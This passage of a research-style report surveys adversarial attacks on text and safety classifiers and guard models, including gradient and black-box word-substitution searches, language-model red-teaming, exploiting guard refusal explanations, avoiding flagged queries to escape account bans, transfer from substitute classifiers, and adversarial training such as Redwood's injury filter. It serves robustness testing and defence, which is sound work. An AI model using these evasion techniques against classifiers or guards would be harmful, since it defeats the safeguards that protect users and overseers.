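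e(π) = π₁e₁ + π₂e₂ + … + π_V e_V,

where V is the number of tokens. If one token has probability 1, the average is that token's own embedding.

Averages alone would recreate the earlier problem. In the toy classifier, an equal mix of the words at (1, 0) and (−1, 2) has the embedding (0, 1) and scores 0.32, well under the threshold. But each word scores 0.68 by itself, so any text drawn from this mixture would be flagged.

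Guo and colleagues reduce the problem with a technique called the Gumbel-softmax. The program stores a number θⱼ for each token at a position. It adds random noise gⱼ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel, then divides by a "temperature" T and converts the results to weights:

π̃ⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ)/T).

When T is small, nearly all the weight goes to one token, and a new draw of noise may shift it to another. Each token gets the most weight with the probability that the numbers θ assign to it. The classifier receives something close to a real text each time, while the formula stays smooth enough for gradients to pass through it. With the mixture in the toy example, about half the draws would land near each of the two words. Both words get high scores, so the gradients would tend to push the search away from the mixture.

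The full objective, which the program minimizes over θ, is

E[ℓ(π̃)] + λ_lm · NLL(π̃) + λ_sim · ρ(x, π̃).

E is the average over random draws. The first term, ℓ, is the margin loss. For a classifier with a single total z and a threshold at z = 0, it equals max(z + κ, 0), so it is zero once z is at least κ below the threshold. The fluency penalty, NLL, measures how improbable the text is under a separate language model. The similarity penalty, ρ, rises as the altered text moves away in meaning from the original x, measured by comparing the two texts' activations in a language model. The two λs weight the penalties.

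After 100 steps, the program draws up to 100 texts from the probabilities, stopping at the first one the classifier gets wrong. The whole search takes about 20 seconds per text. Guo and colleagues ran it on 1,000 texts for each task, against classifiers built from older language models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on four of the tasks before and after the attack.

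| Task | BERT before | BERT after | GPT-2 before | GPT-2 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encyclopaedia topics | 99.2% | 7.1% | 99.2% | 5.2% |
| News topics | 95.1% | 2.5% | 94.8% | 6.6% |
| Business reviews | 97.3% | 4.7% | 97.8% | 2.9% |
| Film reviews | 93.0% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 7.6% |

Some of these successes are doubtful. On news topics with BERT, the altered texts averaged 0.82 in similarity to the originals, well below the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues required on a comparable scale. In one report, "PC Market" became "PC Index" and "personal computers" became "personal consumers". The classifier's label changed from science to business, which may be correct for the altered text. The penalties discourage changes of meaning but don't rule them out, and the researchers accepted every misclassified text without checking it further.

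The method also can't find failures that require inserting or deleting tokens, because it only replaces them. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, it adjusts ten million numbers, far more than it needs to, since most successful attacks change only a few tokens. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) used the Gumbel technique on discrete inputs earlier. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) later applied it to parts of words, with penalties that keep the changes short and hard to see.

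*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) adjusts fewer numbers because a language model first proposes a short list of replacements for each position. It then uses projected gradient descent to adjust the probability of changing each position and the probability of choosing each replacement. At every step it draws 20 texts from these probabilities and averages their gradients, so the classifier always scores actual token sequences.

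### How a gradient search can miss failures

Hou and colleagues ran several attacks on the same three film-review classifiers and allowed each to change a quarter of the words. The table shows how often three of the attacks succeeded.

| Classifier built from | HotFlip | Greedy search | TextGrad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 56.1% | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| RoBERTa | 23.3% | 91.1% | 96.5% |
| ALBERT | 18.4% | 88.5% | 93.5% |

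Someone who had tested the ALBERT classifier only with HotFlip would have judged it fairly robust. Better use of the gradient accounts for only part of the difference between HotFlip and TextGrad. The greedy search, which chose from the same replacements as TextGrad by trying them on the classifier, came within about six percentage points of TextGrad. Much of HotFlip's deficit may therefore come from which words it could use and where it put them.

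A second comparison used a BERT classifier trained to resist word substitutions. The method of Guo and colleagues succeeded on 27.7% of the reviews, and TextGrad succeeded on 92.0%. A tester who relied on the lower figure would have greatly overestimated how much the training protected the classifier.

Besides poor estimates, a search can fail because it reaches a local minimum, a text that no single swap improves although two swaps together would. Suppose a spam classifier flags "buy cheap replica watches" because of "cheap" and "replica", either of which is enough on its own. Replacing one of them barely changes the score, so a search that accepts only improvements may stop before it replaces both. Beam search helps by continuing from several texts at once, including some that are not the best so far. Ebrahimi and colleagues found it clearly better than a search that kept only one text,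 while Wallace and colleagues found little benefit for classifiers and a large one for models that answer questions about a passage. Starting again from other texts may also help, but Wallace and colleagues found that their restarts ended with similar losses. This may be because no better text exists, or because the method misses it each time.

When a score is saturated, the computed gradient can be zero. If the total is 20, the sigmoid gives a score of 0.999999998 and a slope of about two billionths. Software that keeps seven digits rounds the score to 1 and may compute the slope as exactly zero, which makes every estimated change zero too. The margin loss avoids this because it uses the total itself. Rounding a classifier's reported scores to the nearest tenth causes a similar problem for anyone who computes gradients from them, but the classifier still misses all the texts it missed before.

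*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined defences that seemed strong because their gradients were of little use to an attacker. The researchers adapted their attacks to these defences and got past seven of the nine accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) sorts the ways such attacks fail into six kinds, two of them new, and proposes tests that detect them automatically. Some of the failures came from the attack programs, so a tester should check those as well as the classifier.

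Other failures can occur when the result is turned into text. Without the fluency penalty, Guo and colleagues' program tended to produce nonsense words and fragments run together, which the language model behind the filter may not interpret correctly. But a strong penalty may steer a tester's search away from clumsy texts that would have worked.

The tokens a search chooses may also change when they are converted to text and back. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the search chose "jui" and "cy", which together spell "juicy", but the tokenizer splits that word into "juic" and "y". The classifier then receives an input that the search never scored. About 2% of tokens changed, and most of the attacks still worked. Guo and colleagues calculated their success rates after converting the text back to tokens, as any tester should. Wallace and colleagues convert the tokens to text and back after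 each swap, so the search continues from tokens the classifier would actually receive.

A tester whose search finds nothing needs to know whether it would have found a failure if one existed. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes copying the defence as closely as possible, deliberately giving the copy one adversarial example within the allowed set, and running the same attack on it. If the attack misses the planted example, its failure on the original is no evidence of robustness. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested attacks on language-model problems that brute force had already solved, so each was known to have a solution. One gradient-guided search solved 11.1% of them, and the method of Guo and colleagues solved 3.1%. An attack that finds the planted example may still miss others, particularly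 if the planted one was easier to find.

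## How does a search proceed without gradients?

A black-box adversary can't compute gradients. Its access is score-based if each query returns the classifier's score, and decision-based if each query returns only whether the classifier flagged the text. Testers who have the weights also use searches built for these settings, because these searches work even when the gradients are misleading.

A search without gradients combines a set of moves, such as replacing a word with a synonym, with a constraint check and a search rule. The check rejects texts that have become ungrammatical or changed in meaning, and the rule determines which of the remaining texts to try next. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) criticizes researchers for often changing the moves or constraints when they proposed a new rule, so nobody could tell which change had raised the success rate.

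### Greedy search

Suppose a toy spam filter gives "claim your free prize today" a score of 0.92 and flags anything above 0.5. If each of the five words has three permitted substitutes, there are 4⁵ − 1 = 1,023 altered texts. A greedy search scores all 15 texts with one substitution, keeps the lowest-scoring one and continues from there. The first step takes 16 queries, including one for the original text. The second takes 12, because the search changes each word at most once.

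TextFooler saves queries by first working out which words matter. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, define the importance of a word w in a text X as

I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w),

where F is the score for the correct label. They add a second term when deleting the word changes the label. In the toy example, the ranking takes five queries on top of the one for the original.

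| Deleted word | Score without it | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| claim | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| your | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| free | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| prize | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| today | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The search starts with "free". A thesaurus might offer "loose", but the constraint check rejects it without a query. The three permitted substitutes are "complimentary", "gratis" and "costless", which score 0.66, 0.81 and 0.74, so the search keeps "complimentary". After 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 queries, the filter still flags the text. The search then tries replacing "prize" with "award" (0.55), "gift" (0.47) and "reward" (0.61). It keeps "gift", and "claim your complimentary gift today" passes the filter after 12 queries. A greedy search without the ranking would have used 28 queries to make two changes. The saving grows with the length of the text. Changing 10 words in a 200-word text, with 10 substitutes for each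 word, takes about 300 queries with the ranking and 19,600 without it.

TextFooler takes up to 50 of the nearest words as substitutes, keeps those with the same part of speech, and skips words such as "the". If several substitutes fool the classifier, it picks the one that best preserves the meaning. Jin and colleagues ran it against classifiers built from BERT, with these results:

| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Queries per text |
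| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, single sentences | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 166 |
| Film reviews, whole documents | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 1,134 |
| Business reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 827 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 60 |

Some bad substitutes passed the constraint check. In one altered text, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other".

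### Beam search and genetic search

Beam search, which Ebrahimi and colleagues guided with gradients, also works with scores alone. It continues from the b best texts instead of one, so it takes roughly b times as many queries as greedy search.

A genetic search maintains a population of altered texts and combines them. The version in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* starts with 60 texts, each with one word changed. To change a word, the program picks one at random, finds the eight words closest to it in meaning, uses a language model to choose the four that best fit the context, and keeps whichever moves the classifier's score furthest towards the wrong label. It then draws pairs of parent texts, favouring those with better scores. Each pair produces a child text that takes the word at each position from either parent at random, and the program changes one more word in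 the child. The best text passes unchanged into the next generation.

In the earlier spam filter example, either "cheap" or "replica" is enough to get "buy cheap replica watches" flagged. One parent may have replaced "cheap" and the other "replica", barely changing either score, but a child can inherit both replacements and pass the filter. With four candidates for each change and 60 texts per generation, a search that runs for the maximum of 20 generations takes about 4,800 queries.

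This genetic search fooled a film-review classifier on 97% of the reviews it had labelled correctly, changing 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy search that made the same kind of change without a population succeeded on 52%. The genetic search succeeded 70% of the time on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the sentence to be altered averaged nine words. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) still uses the same basic scheme of selection, recombination and mutation.

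### The search rules on equal terms

Yoo and colleagues tested every search rule with the same moves and constraints. They also included particle swarm optimization, which keeps a population of texts, as a genetic search does, but pulls each text towards its own best earlier version and the best text found by any member. The table shows results against BERT classifiers, with all rules using the same synonym dictionary. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

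| Search rule | Business reviews: success | Queries | Film-review sentences: success | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Greedy, words in random order | 53.9% | 118 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

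The genetic search used more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 comparisons and succeeded more often in only one. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for a sentence or two and importance ranking for longer texts, unless queries are plentiful. They also tested ranking words by the gradient, which requires white-box access. Ranking by deleting or masking each word did at least as well in 12 of the 15 comparisons, so the lack of gradients made little difference for this purpose.

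The choice of moves and constraints mattered more than the search rule. Beam search on business reviews succeeded 42.7% of the time with the strictest set of synonyms and 95.6% with the loosest.

Ranking the words mostly helps a searcher who wants to change few of them. Jin and colleagues, who found the ranking crucial, held the share of changed words fixed. After their attack, the classifier's accuracy on film-review sentences was 11.5% with ranking and 68.3% with words picked at random. Yoo and colleagues found only a small gap between ranked and random order, but they let the random-order search continue to the end of the text. On business reviews where the attack succeeded under every ordering rule, random order changed 11.2% of the words, compared with 9.4% for deletion ranking.

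*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) tests a cruder method, random search, which picks a word and a substitute at random, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats until the label flips or it reaches a limit. Under strict constraints, random search succeeded on 17.3% of film-review sentences with about 15 queries, while greedy search succeeded on 20.6% with 35. Without the constraints, random search succeeded on 98.7% with 16 queries, and greedy search on all of them with about 1,100. However, random search changed 37.5% of the words, compared with 9.2% for greedy search.

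Berger and colleagues attribute the first result to a lack of choice. Under the strict constraints, the average word had fewer than one permitted substitute, so even an elaborate search had almost no options to compare. They conclude that such benchmarks cannot be used to distinguish good search rules from bad ones. Random search is still useful to a tester, because if a few random substitutions fool a safety classifier and the texts are still unsafe, an attacker does not need a better method.

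### When the searcher sees only yes or no

A provider can easily hide the score. The guard model in *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) grades each request from 0 to 9, and a program averages the digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each. The user never sees this average, only a fixed refusal or an answer from the language model behind the guard.

In the worked example above, 11 of the 12 queries would have returned "flagged". Deleting "free" would have looked no different from deleting "your", so the search could not have ranked the words or identified "complimentary" as a step forward.

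Suppose a 20-word text has five possible substitutes for each word and passes the classifier only with three particular substitutions. If each of the three lowers the score by itself, a greedy search that sees scores finds them in 100 + 95 + 90 = 285 queries. If the searcher sees only decisions but knows that three words have to change, there are 142,500 combinations to search, which takes about 71,000 queries on average.

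Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, avoid this problem by making large changes first and then reducing them. Their program replaces up to 30% of the words with random synonyms until the classifier makes a mistake. It then restores original words as long as the mistake persists. Finally, a genetic search makes the text as similar as possible to the original, rejecting any version that the classifier gets right. The program can measure similarity without the classifier, so this last stage has a smooth quantity to improve.

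A misuser might stop at the first text that gets past the classifier, if it still asks for what they want. For a tester, the later stages make it more likely that the text is still unsafe, and so that the classifier has made a genuine mistake. But the search can't begin unless at least one of the random texts gets past the classifier.

Later work tries to use fewer decisions. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *LBA* that greedy methods rule out combinations they might need later by fixing one word and moving on. Their program keeps revisiting the words it has changed. It counts how often a change at each position came with a wrong label, and uses these counts, along with similarity and fluency, to choose which candidates to query. The paper reports better results than earlier decision-based methods on six language models.

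### Language models that propose the texts

All these searches replace words with others from a list. A language model can instead write a new text, and so can a person, with or without help from software.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) describes a test of a DeepMind chatbot before its release. A language model wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier judged whether the answers were offensive. Prompted with only the start of a list of questions, the language model wrote half a million, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive answer.

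Perez and colleagues then used these failures to find more. They put some in the prompt as examples, trained the questioning model on them, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward it for questions whose answers the classifier judged offensive. The success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because asking people what they would do if they were invisible worked well. A high success rate can therefore come from exploiting the same weakness repeatedly. A penalty for straying too far from the model's earlier behaviour made the questions more varied but produced fewer failures.

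To test a safety classifier this way, the language model writes unsafe texts and the search looks for those the classifier misses. A person or another system has to judge whether each text is unsafe, because the classifier can't identify its own misses. The same kind of search can supply training data. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), a generator writes prompts meant to fool a small guard model, and the guard model's errors go into the next round of training.

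A language model can also use refusals that include an explanation. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies guard models that approve or reject the actions of an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software. In one example, a user asks the agent to adjust a rent payment after reading the landlord's notice, in which an attacker has planted new bank details. If the guard refuses without explanation, the attacker learns little, but the agent gives up on adjusting the payment. If the guard explains that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the agent looks for a second record and the attacker forges one.

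Man and colleagues used a language model as the attacker, and it read every refusal before its next attempt. It succeeded in 30.3% of cases against a guard that gave no reasons, and in 39.3% when the guard followed hand-written rules for explaining refusals. They then let the guard revise its written instructions over repeated rounds against such an attacker, learning which explanations had helped the agent and which the attacker had exploited. The attacker's success rate fell to 31.1%, while the agent completed 9.8 percentage points more of its legitimate tasks under attack. On their main benchmark, a scenario counted as a success for the attacker if any of five attempts succeeded. Averaged over three agents, the attacker succeeded in 78.4% of scenarios without a guard and 14.1% with the trained one. The test used only one model as the attacker, and a more capable one might do better.

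### Query budgets

Most studies count all queries alike, but a provider doesn't treat them alike. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, propose the formula

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries and Q_flagged the number that the classifier flags. The basic cost c₀ is usually tiny, while c_flagged includes the risk of losing the account. Suppose a query costs one cent, and the provider closes an account after ten flagged texts, so that the searcher has to buy another for $20. Each flagged query then costs about $2 more. The 12 queries in the toy example, 11 of them flagged, cost $22.12 instead of 12 cents.

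Debenedetti and colleagues measured several decision-based attacks on image classifiers and found that at least half of each attack's queries were flagged. They also showed that attacks designed to avoid flagged queries can reduce them by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though some then need hundreds of times more unflagged queries. Banning users for flagged queries is therefore a weaker defense than older attacks suggest, and it works better combined with a limit on all queries. They recommend that researchers report both counts so that readers can decide how much weight to give each.

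Query limits also affect which search rule is best. At 100 queries a day, beam search on business reviews would take 97 days per text, with a 67.3% success rate, while deletion ranking would take less than three days, with a 54.3% success rate. Both rules need the classifier's scores, so neither works in this form if the provider hides those scores.

None of these measures affects a search run on a substitute classifier. A searcher can find texts that fool the substitute and send only those to the target. When Jin and colleagues tested this on whole film reviews, classifiers correctly labelled 75% to 90% of the texts made to fool a different classifier, mostly not far below their usual accuracy of about 90%. On sentence pairs, accuracy fell from between 84% and 89% to between 49% and 68%. If the provider uses a guard model with public weights, the substitute can be an exact copy, and the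 searcher may not need to send any text that gets flagged.

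## Does training on the failures found make a classifier robust?

A developer who finds texts that a classifier misses can label them correctly, add them to the training data and retrain the classifier. Researchers call this adversarial training. The retrained classifier usually catches most of the texts that fooled the old one, but it is harder to establish whether it also catches texts that nobody has found yet.

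### The objective and the loop

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights, written θ, to make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each example with the worst loss in a set around it:

min_θ Σᵢ max { L(θ; x′, yᵢ) : x′ ∈ S(xᵢ) }.

Here xᵢ is a training text, yᵢ its correct label, S(xᵢ) the perturbation set around it and L the loss. In the inner problem, the adversary searches S(xᵢ) for the text with the highest loss. The developer's outer problem is to adjust the weights until even that text has a low loss.

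For most sets of texts, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the developer uses the worst text that a search finds. If the search misses a kind of failure, the training loss can fall almost to zero while that failure remains. Changing the weights also changes which texts fool the classifier. The developer therefore repeatedly searches for failures, labels them, and retrains.

The toy spam filter flagged "claim your free prize today" but passed "claim your complimentary gift today". Suppose the developer adds the second message to the training data as spam. The filter may learn to treat "complimentary" and "gift" as signs of spam, in which case the next search will use other words and the filter may block some birthday messages. Or it may learn something more general about messages that offer something for nothing. Either change would make the filter catch the second message, so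 the developer needs a new search to tell which one occurred.

Christiano describes how a developer could run out of time to find failures and train on them. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. A developer would find the 24th after about six months and the 25th after about a year. Users who together put in a thousand times as much effort would find about ten more.

### An injury filter for stories

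Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research tried the loop on a task that Christiano had proposed. A language model trained on fan fiction received three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A classifier scored the new sentence, and if the score was above the threshold, the system discarded it and generated another, giving up after 100 attempts. The aim was never to let through a sentence in which a character was injured. To count, an injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and either new or worse than the opening had led the reader to expect. Illness and death counted too. The team chose this task because people without training could recognise a failure and a small model could do the task reasonably well.

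The team built the classifier on DeBERTa, a language model with 304 million parameters. The classifier's first training set contained 166,210 labelled snippets, each with an opening and a continuation. Only 2.4% of ordinary snippets described an injury, so the team used simple rules to pick more violent stories. One rule picked stories in which "sliced" appeared near a weapon and food wasn't mentioned. These rules raised the share of training snippets that described an injury to 10%.

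The team then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first, hired writers typed snippets into a web page that showed the classifier's score, and could submit any snippet that scored below 5% and that they believed described an injury. In the second, OpenAI's GPT-3 paraphrased the writers' snippets, and the team kept only paraphrases that the classifier let through. In the third, the writers had help from a rewriting tool. Labellers then checked every snippet:

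| Round | Snippets added to training | Labelled as injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

Many of the supposed failures were therefore not failures. If the team had assumed that every snippet described an injury instead of labelling them, it would have trained the classifier to flag thousands of harmless sentences.

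The tool combined a search program with a person's judgement. It highlighted the tokens that most influenced the classifier's score, measured by the size of the gradient at each token's embedding. When the writer clicked on a token, the tool listed replacements that a second language model had proposed to fit the gap, sorted by how far each would lower the score. The writer could also insert new tokens or type anything by hand. The tool needed no synonym list or similarity limit because the writer could reject any change that removed the injury.

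To measure progress, the team had the writers attack the original classifier and the three trained after successive rounds. Each day for two weeks, each writer received one of the four at random, without knowing which. The threshold was now much stricter, at about 0.2%. A smaller experiment measured how long the writers took without the tool. The table gives the average working time per failure found.

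| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training therefore roughly doubled the work of finding a failure. The 44-minute figure is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. Even against the final classifier, a writer with the tool could find more than a dozen failures in a working day. Finding one by chance would take far longer. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that about one in every 33,000 sentences the original classifier accepted contained an injury.

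The team also ran each classifier on the snippets that had fooled the others. Later classifiers caught most of the attacks aimed at earlier ones. Snippets that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, so most of its remaining weaknesses were old ones that training had not removed.

On ordinary data, adversarial training made no measurable difference. All four classifiers, including the original, missed 2 or 3 of 2,447 injuries and flagged between 24.5% and 27.8% of the safe snippets. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this reliability to the strict threshold, which was practical because the generator can always write another sentence. When people compared filtered continuations with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. A chatbot provider can't use such a strict threshold for an input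 classifier, because a user whose harmless request is blocked still needs an answer to that request. Anthropic set its exchange classifier to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1/250 of the share of safe snippets that the injury filter rejected.

The researchers also tried to replace the human writers with a language model. They had no automatic way to tell whether a snippet described an injury, so they trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded the language model for snippets on which the two disagreed strongly. The classifiers often disagreed because one had flagged something harmless, and the snippets soon became repetitive. The researchers also saw a limit in principle, because if a language model could reliably recognise injuries that the best classifier misses, one could extract that ability and use it as a better classifier. This limit does not apply to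 a person with knowledge that neither model has.

### The team's correction

Redwood Research first announced these results as progress towards highly reliable systems. It later added a notice saying the announcement had been too positive, and published a less favourable account.

After the paper came out, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a story in which a character's eyes explode and he dies on the spot. The classifier gave the story a 0.10% probability of describing an injury, low enough to pass even the strict threshold. Most of the failures that the hired writers had found in the final classifier were much milder. In one of the worst that Ziegler and colleagues had picked out, a woman in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies only that he has died.

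The team also found that the classifier had hardly learned from its adversarial examples. At a threshold of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as safe, although about two-thirds of them described injuries. The team thought the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 human-written attacks.

The team also blamed the way it had collected the examples. The instructions told writers to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote sentences in which the injury was only just present. In a typical sentence, the reader has to infer that someone's throat was slit the day before. The training data therefore contained few disguised descriptions of blatant injuries, so it is not surprising that the classifier kept missing them. The team had also retrained the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted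 rewrites, so writers who found a trick could keep using it.

Another explanation was the task itself. A classifier could fail because it did not understand that something in the story would hurt someone, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes. The team was mainly interested in AI systems that cause harm on purpose, and decided that it should have picked a task in which only a capable system can fail badly. That change makes sense for the team's purposes, but it doesn't help developers of safety classifiers, because people can exploit a classifier's misunderstandings to misuse a system.

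The team's own choices could explain the weak results, so it did not conclude that adversarial training doesn't work. One reader pointed out that GPT-3 recognised the exploding eyes when told to go through the text step by step. A team member replied that this was to be expected, because the text was written to fool a different model, and that the relevant question was how long it would take to fool GPT-3 with the same tool. The same caution applies to testing a retrained classifier on attacks collected against an earlier one.

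### Searching over activations

The writers had to produce complete snippets, and some failing inputs are very hard to produce. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* takes up Christiano's proposal to ask the adversary only for what he calls a pseudo-input, a description of an input on which the model would fail. For the model that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, the adversary could give the description "a text that contains the two factors" without knowing what the factors are.

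Christiano sets two conditions on the descriptions an adversary may use. It should still be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if it misbehaves on any, the adversary should be able to find one of those easily. Permitting more descriptions makes the adversary's search easier but makes the first condition harder to meet. Some descriptions must be excluded altogether, such as "an input that makes this model fail", because no model could behave acceptably on a description that includes its own failure.

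The essay also proposes weighting each description by the probability that a matching input will arrive when the model is in use, instead of drawing up a strict list of permitted descriptions. This seems less suitable for a safety classifier, because an adversary picks the input and may well pick one that was improbable until someone discovered that the classifier misses it.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use a more concrete relaxation. They split the model into its early layers f, which turn the input into activations, and its later layers g, which turn the activations into an answer. The adversary changes the activations directly:

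min_θ Σᵢ max { L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε }.

This objective is much like the earlier one, but δ now changes the model's activations and leaves the text unchanged. Activations are continuous, so projected gradient descent works directly, without rounding the result to real tokens. Casper and colleagues hope that a small change to the activations can produce the same internal state as some unusual text nobody has thought of, and that training on the change will also protect against that text. They do not expect a real attacker to change activations directly.

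The first toy classifier in this report shows how the choice of ε can help or hurt. It computed 2a − b − 0.5 from the last two activations, (a, b), and flagged a text if the total was above zero. An unsafe text at (1.5, 0.5) had a total of 2.0. Suppose a safe text lies at (0.5, 1.0), with a total of −0.5. The classifier labels both correctly, but the safe text is close to the boundary. With ε = 0.5, the adversary can move each point by up to 0.5, which is enough to raise the safe text's total to about 0.6 and cause a false positive. Training can fix this by subtracting 1.25 instead of 0.5, which puts the boundary halfway between the two points. The classifier then labels every point within 0.5 of the safe text as safe and every point within 0.5 of the unsafe text as unsafe. It will therefore be right about any unusual safe text whose activations fall near the safe point, even one that nobody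 has written yet.

If the adversary can now move each point by 0.6, the two regions overlap, because the points are only about 1.12 apart. No boundary can give both labels to the overlap, so training must either push the points further apart by changing the earlier layers or leave some errors. Perhaps no real text produces activations in the overlap. The classifier would then be using capacity on inputs that do not exist, and might get worse on those that do. To limit this waste, Casper and colleagues kept every changed activation within the range they observed in unchanged examples.

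They tested the method on Redwood's injury data with a DeBERTa classifier, the type Redwood had used. First they planted eight errors by adding eight mislabelled snippets to the training data 250 times each. They then trained the classifier further on clean data in one of three ways: with attacks on the token embeddings, with attacks on the third of 24 layers, or with random changes to that layer. They used the human attacks from the Redwood project as the test. Across many settings, the layer-three attacks gave slightly better trade-offs between performance on ordinary and attacked data than the embedding attacks. By the researchers' measure, the advantage was 1.1% on the human attacks and 1.0% on the planted errors. In a similar experiment with photographs, the advantage was 68% on 18 kinds of attack that training had not included.

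The advantage on text is too small to support a strong conclusion. Casper and colleagues chose the layer by comparing results across layers, which may have favoured the new method a little. None of the three training methods used altered texts, so the experiment does not show how attacks on activations compare with a training loop like Redwood's. The test snippets were also old, and nobody wrote new attacks against the retrained classifiers. In Redwood's own tests, classifiers that caught most old attacks still failed on new ones within half an hour.

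Training against one kind of attack can also make a model more vulnerable to others. When Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers against small-norm changes to the pixels, most became less robust to the other attacks. Some settings of both input-based and activation-based training also made a language model with a planted trigger respond to it more strongly, although no training example contained the trigger.

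### Larger models and more computing power

Redwood's team suspected that its model was too small. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues at FAR.AI, another research organisation, measured how size affects robustness. They made classifiers from Pythia language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Two of the six tasks were to recognise spam and to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Two others were to pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations. The last two were to decide whether two passwords match and which of two words is longer, and a program could check the answers.

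In the main experiments, the adversary could add a short suffix to each text. Greedy coordinate gradient, the white-box search described earlier, optimised a separate 10-token suffix for each text. BEAST, a black-box method, built a 25-token suffix one token at a time, keeping the seven best versions at each step. A third attack tried random suffixes. An attack succeeded if it made the classifier change a correct answer.

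Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the gradient attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no difference. Results for the Qwen models were equally mixed. Giving the attacker more computing power raised the success rate smoothly in every case.

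Howe and colleagues then ran the loop without human labellers. In each round, a program attacked 200 training texts and added the results to a pool, keeping the original labels. It then retrained the classifier on 1,000 texts, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest clean, favouring recent attacks and those with a high loss. The attacks grew stronger from round to round, because after several rounds a classifier could resist an attack of fixed strength almost completely. On several tasks, the attacks' success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and with more rounds it fell below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on clean data usually stayed the same or improved.

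These results are much better than Redwood's, but the problem was easier. The unsafe part of the text never changed and the adversary controlled only a few tokens at the end, whereas Redwood's writers could rewrite the whole story. The attacks also didn't change a text's true label, either by design or, on the less artificial tasks, according to checks on a sample.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computing that smaller models reached the same level with less computing overall. Larger models also gained no extra advantage from their size during training, and those that started out more robust stayed ahead by about the same proportion.

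The researchers calculated how much compute the attacker needed to succeed on 2% of texts after each amount of adversarial training. At every model size, this grew more slowly than the compute the defender used for training. If it grew as the square root, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would only force the attacker to use twice as much. The attacker would therefore gain an advantage if both sides doubled their compute.

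For larger models, the whole curve shifted in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues conclude that defence might eventually take less compute than attack if this trend continues, though they have no evidence that it will. They compare how fast each side's compute grows, but the two sides also use compute differently. The developer trains once, while the attacker must search again for each text unless one suffix works on many. Methods that find training examples with less compute, such as attacks on activations, might also change the balance.

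*Risk Under Pressure*, a more recent study, measured the computing needed to break chat models rather than classifiers.

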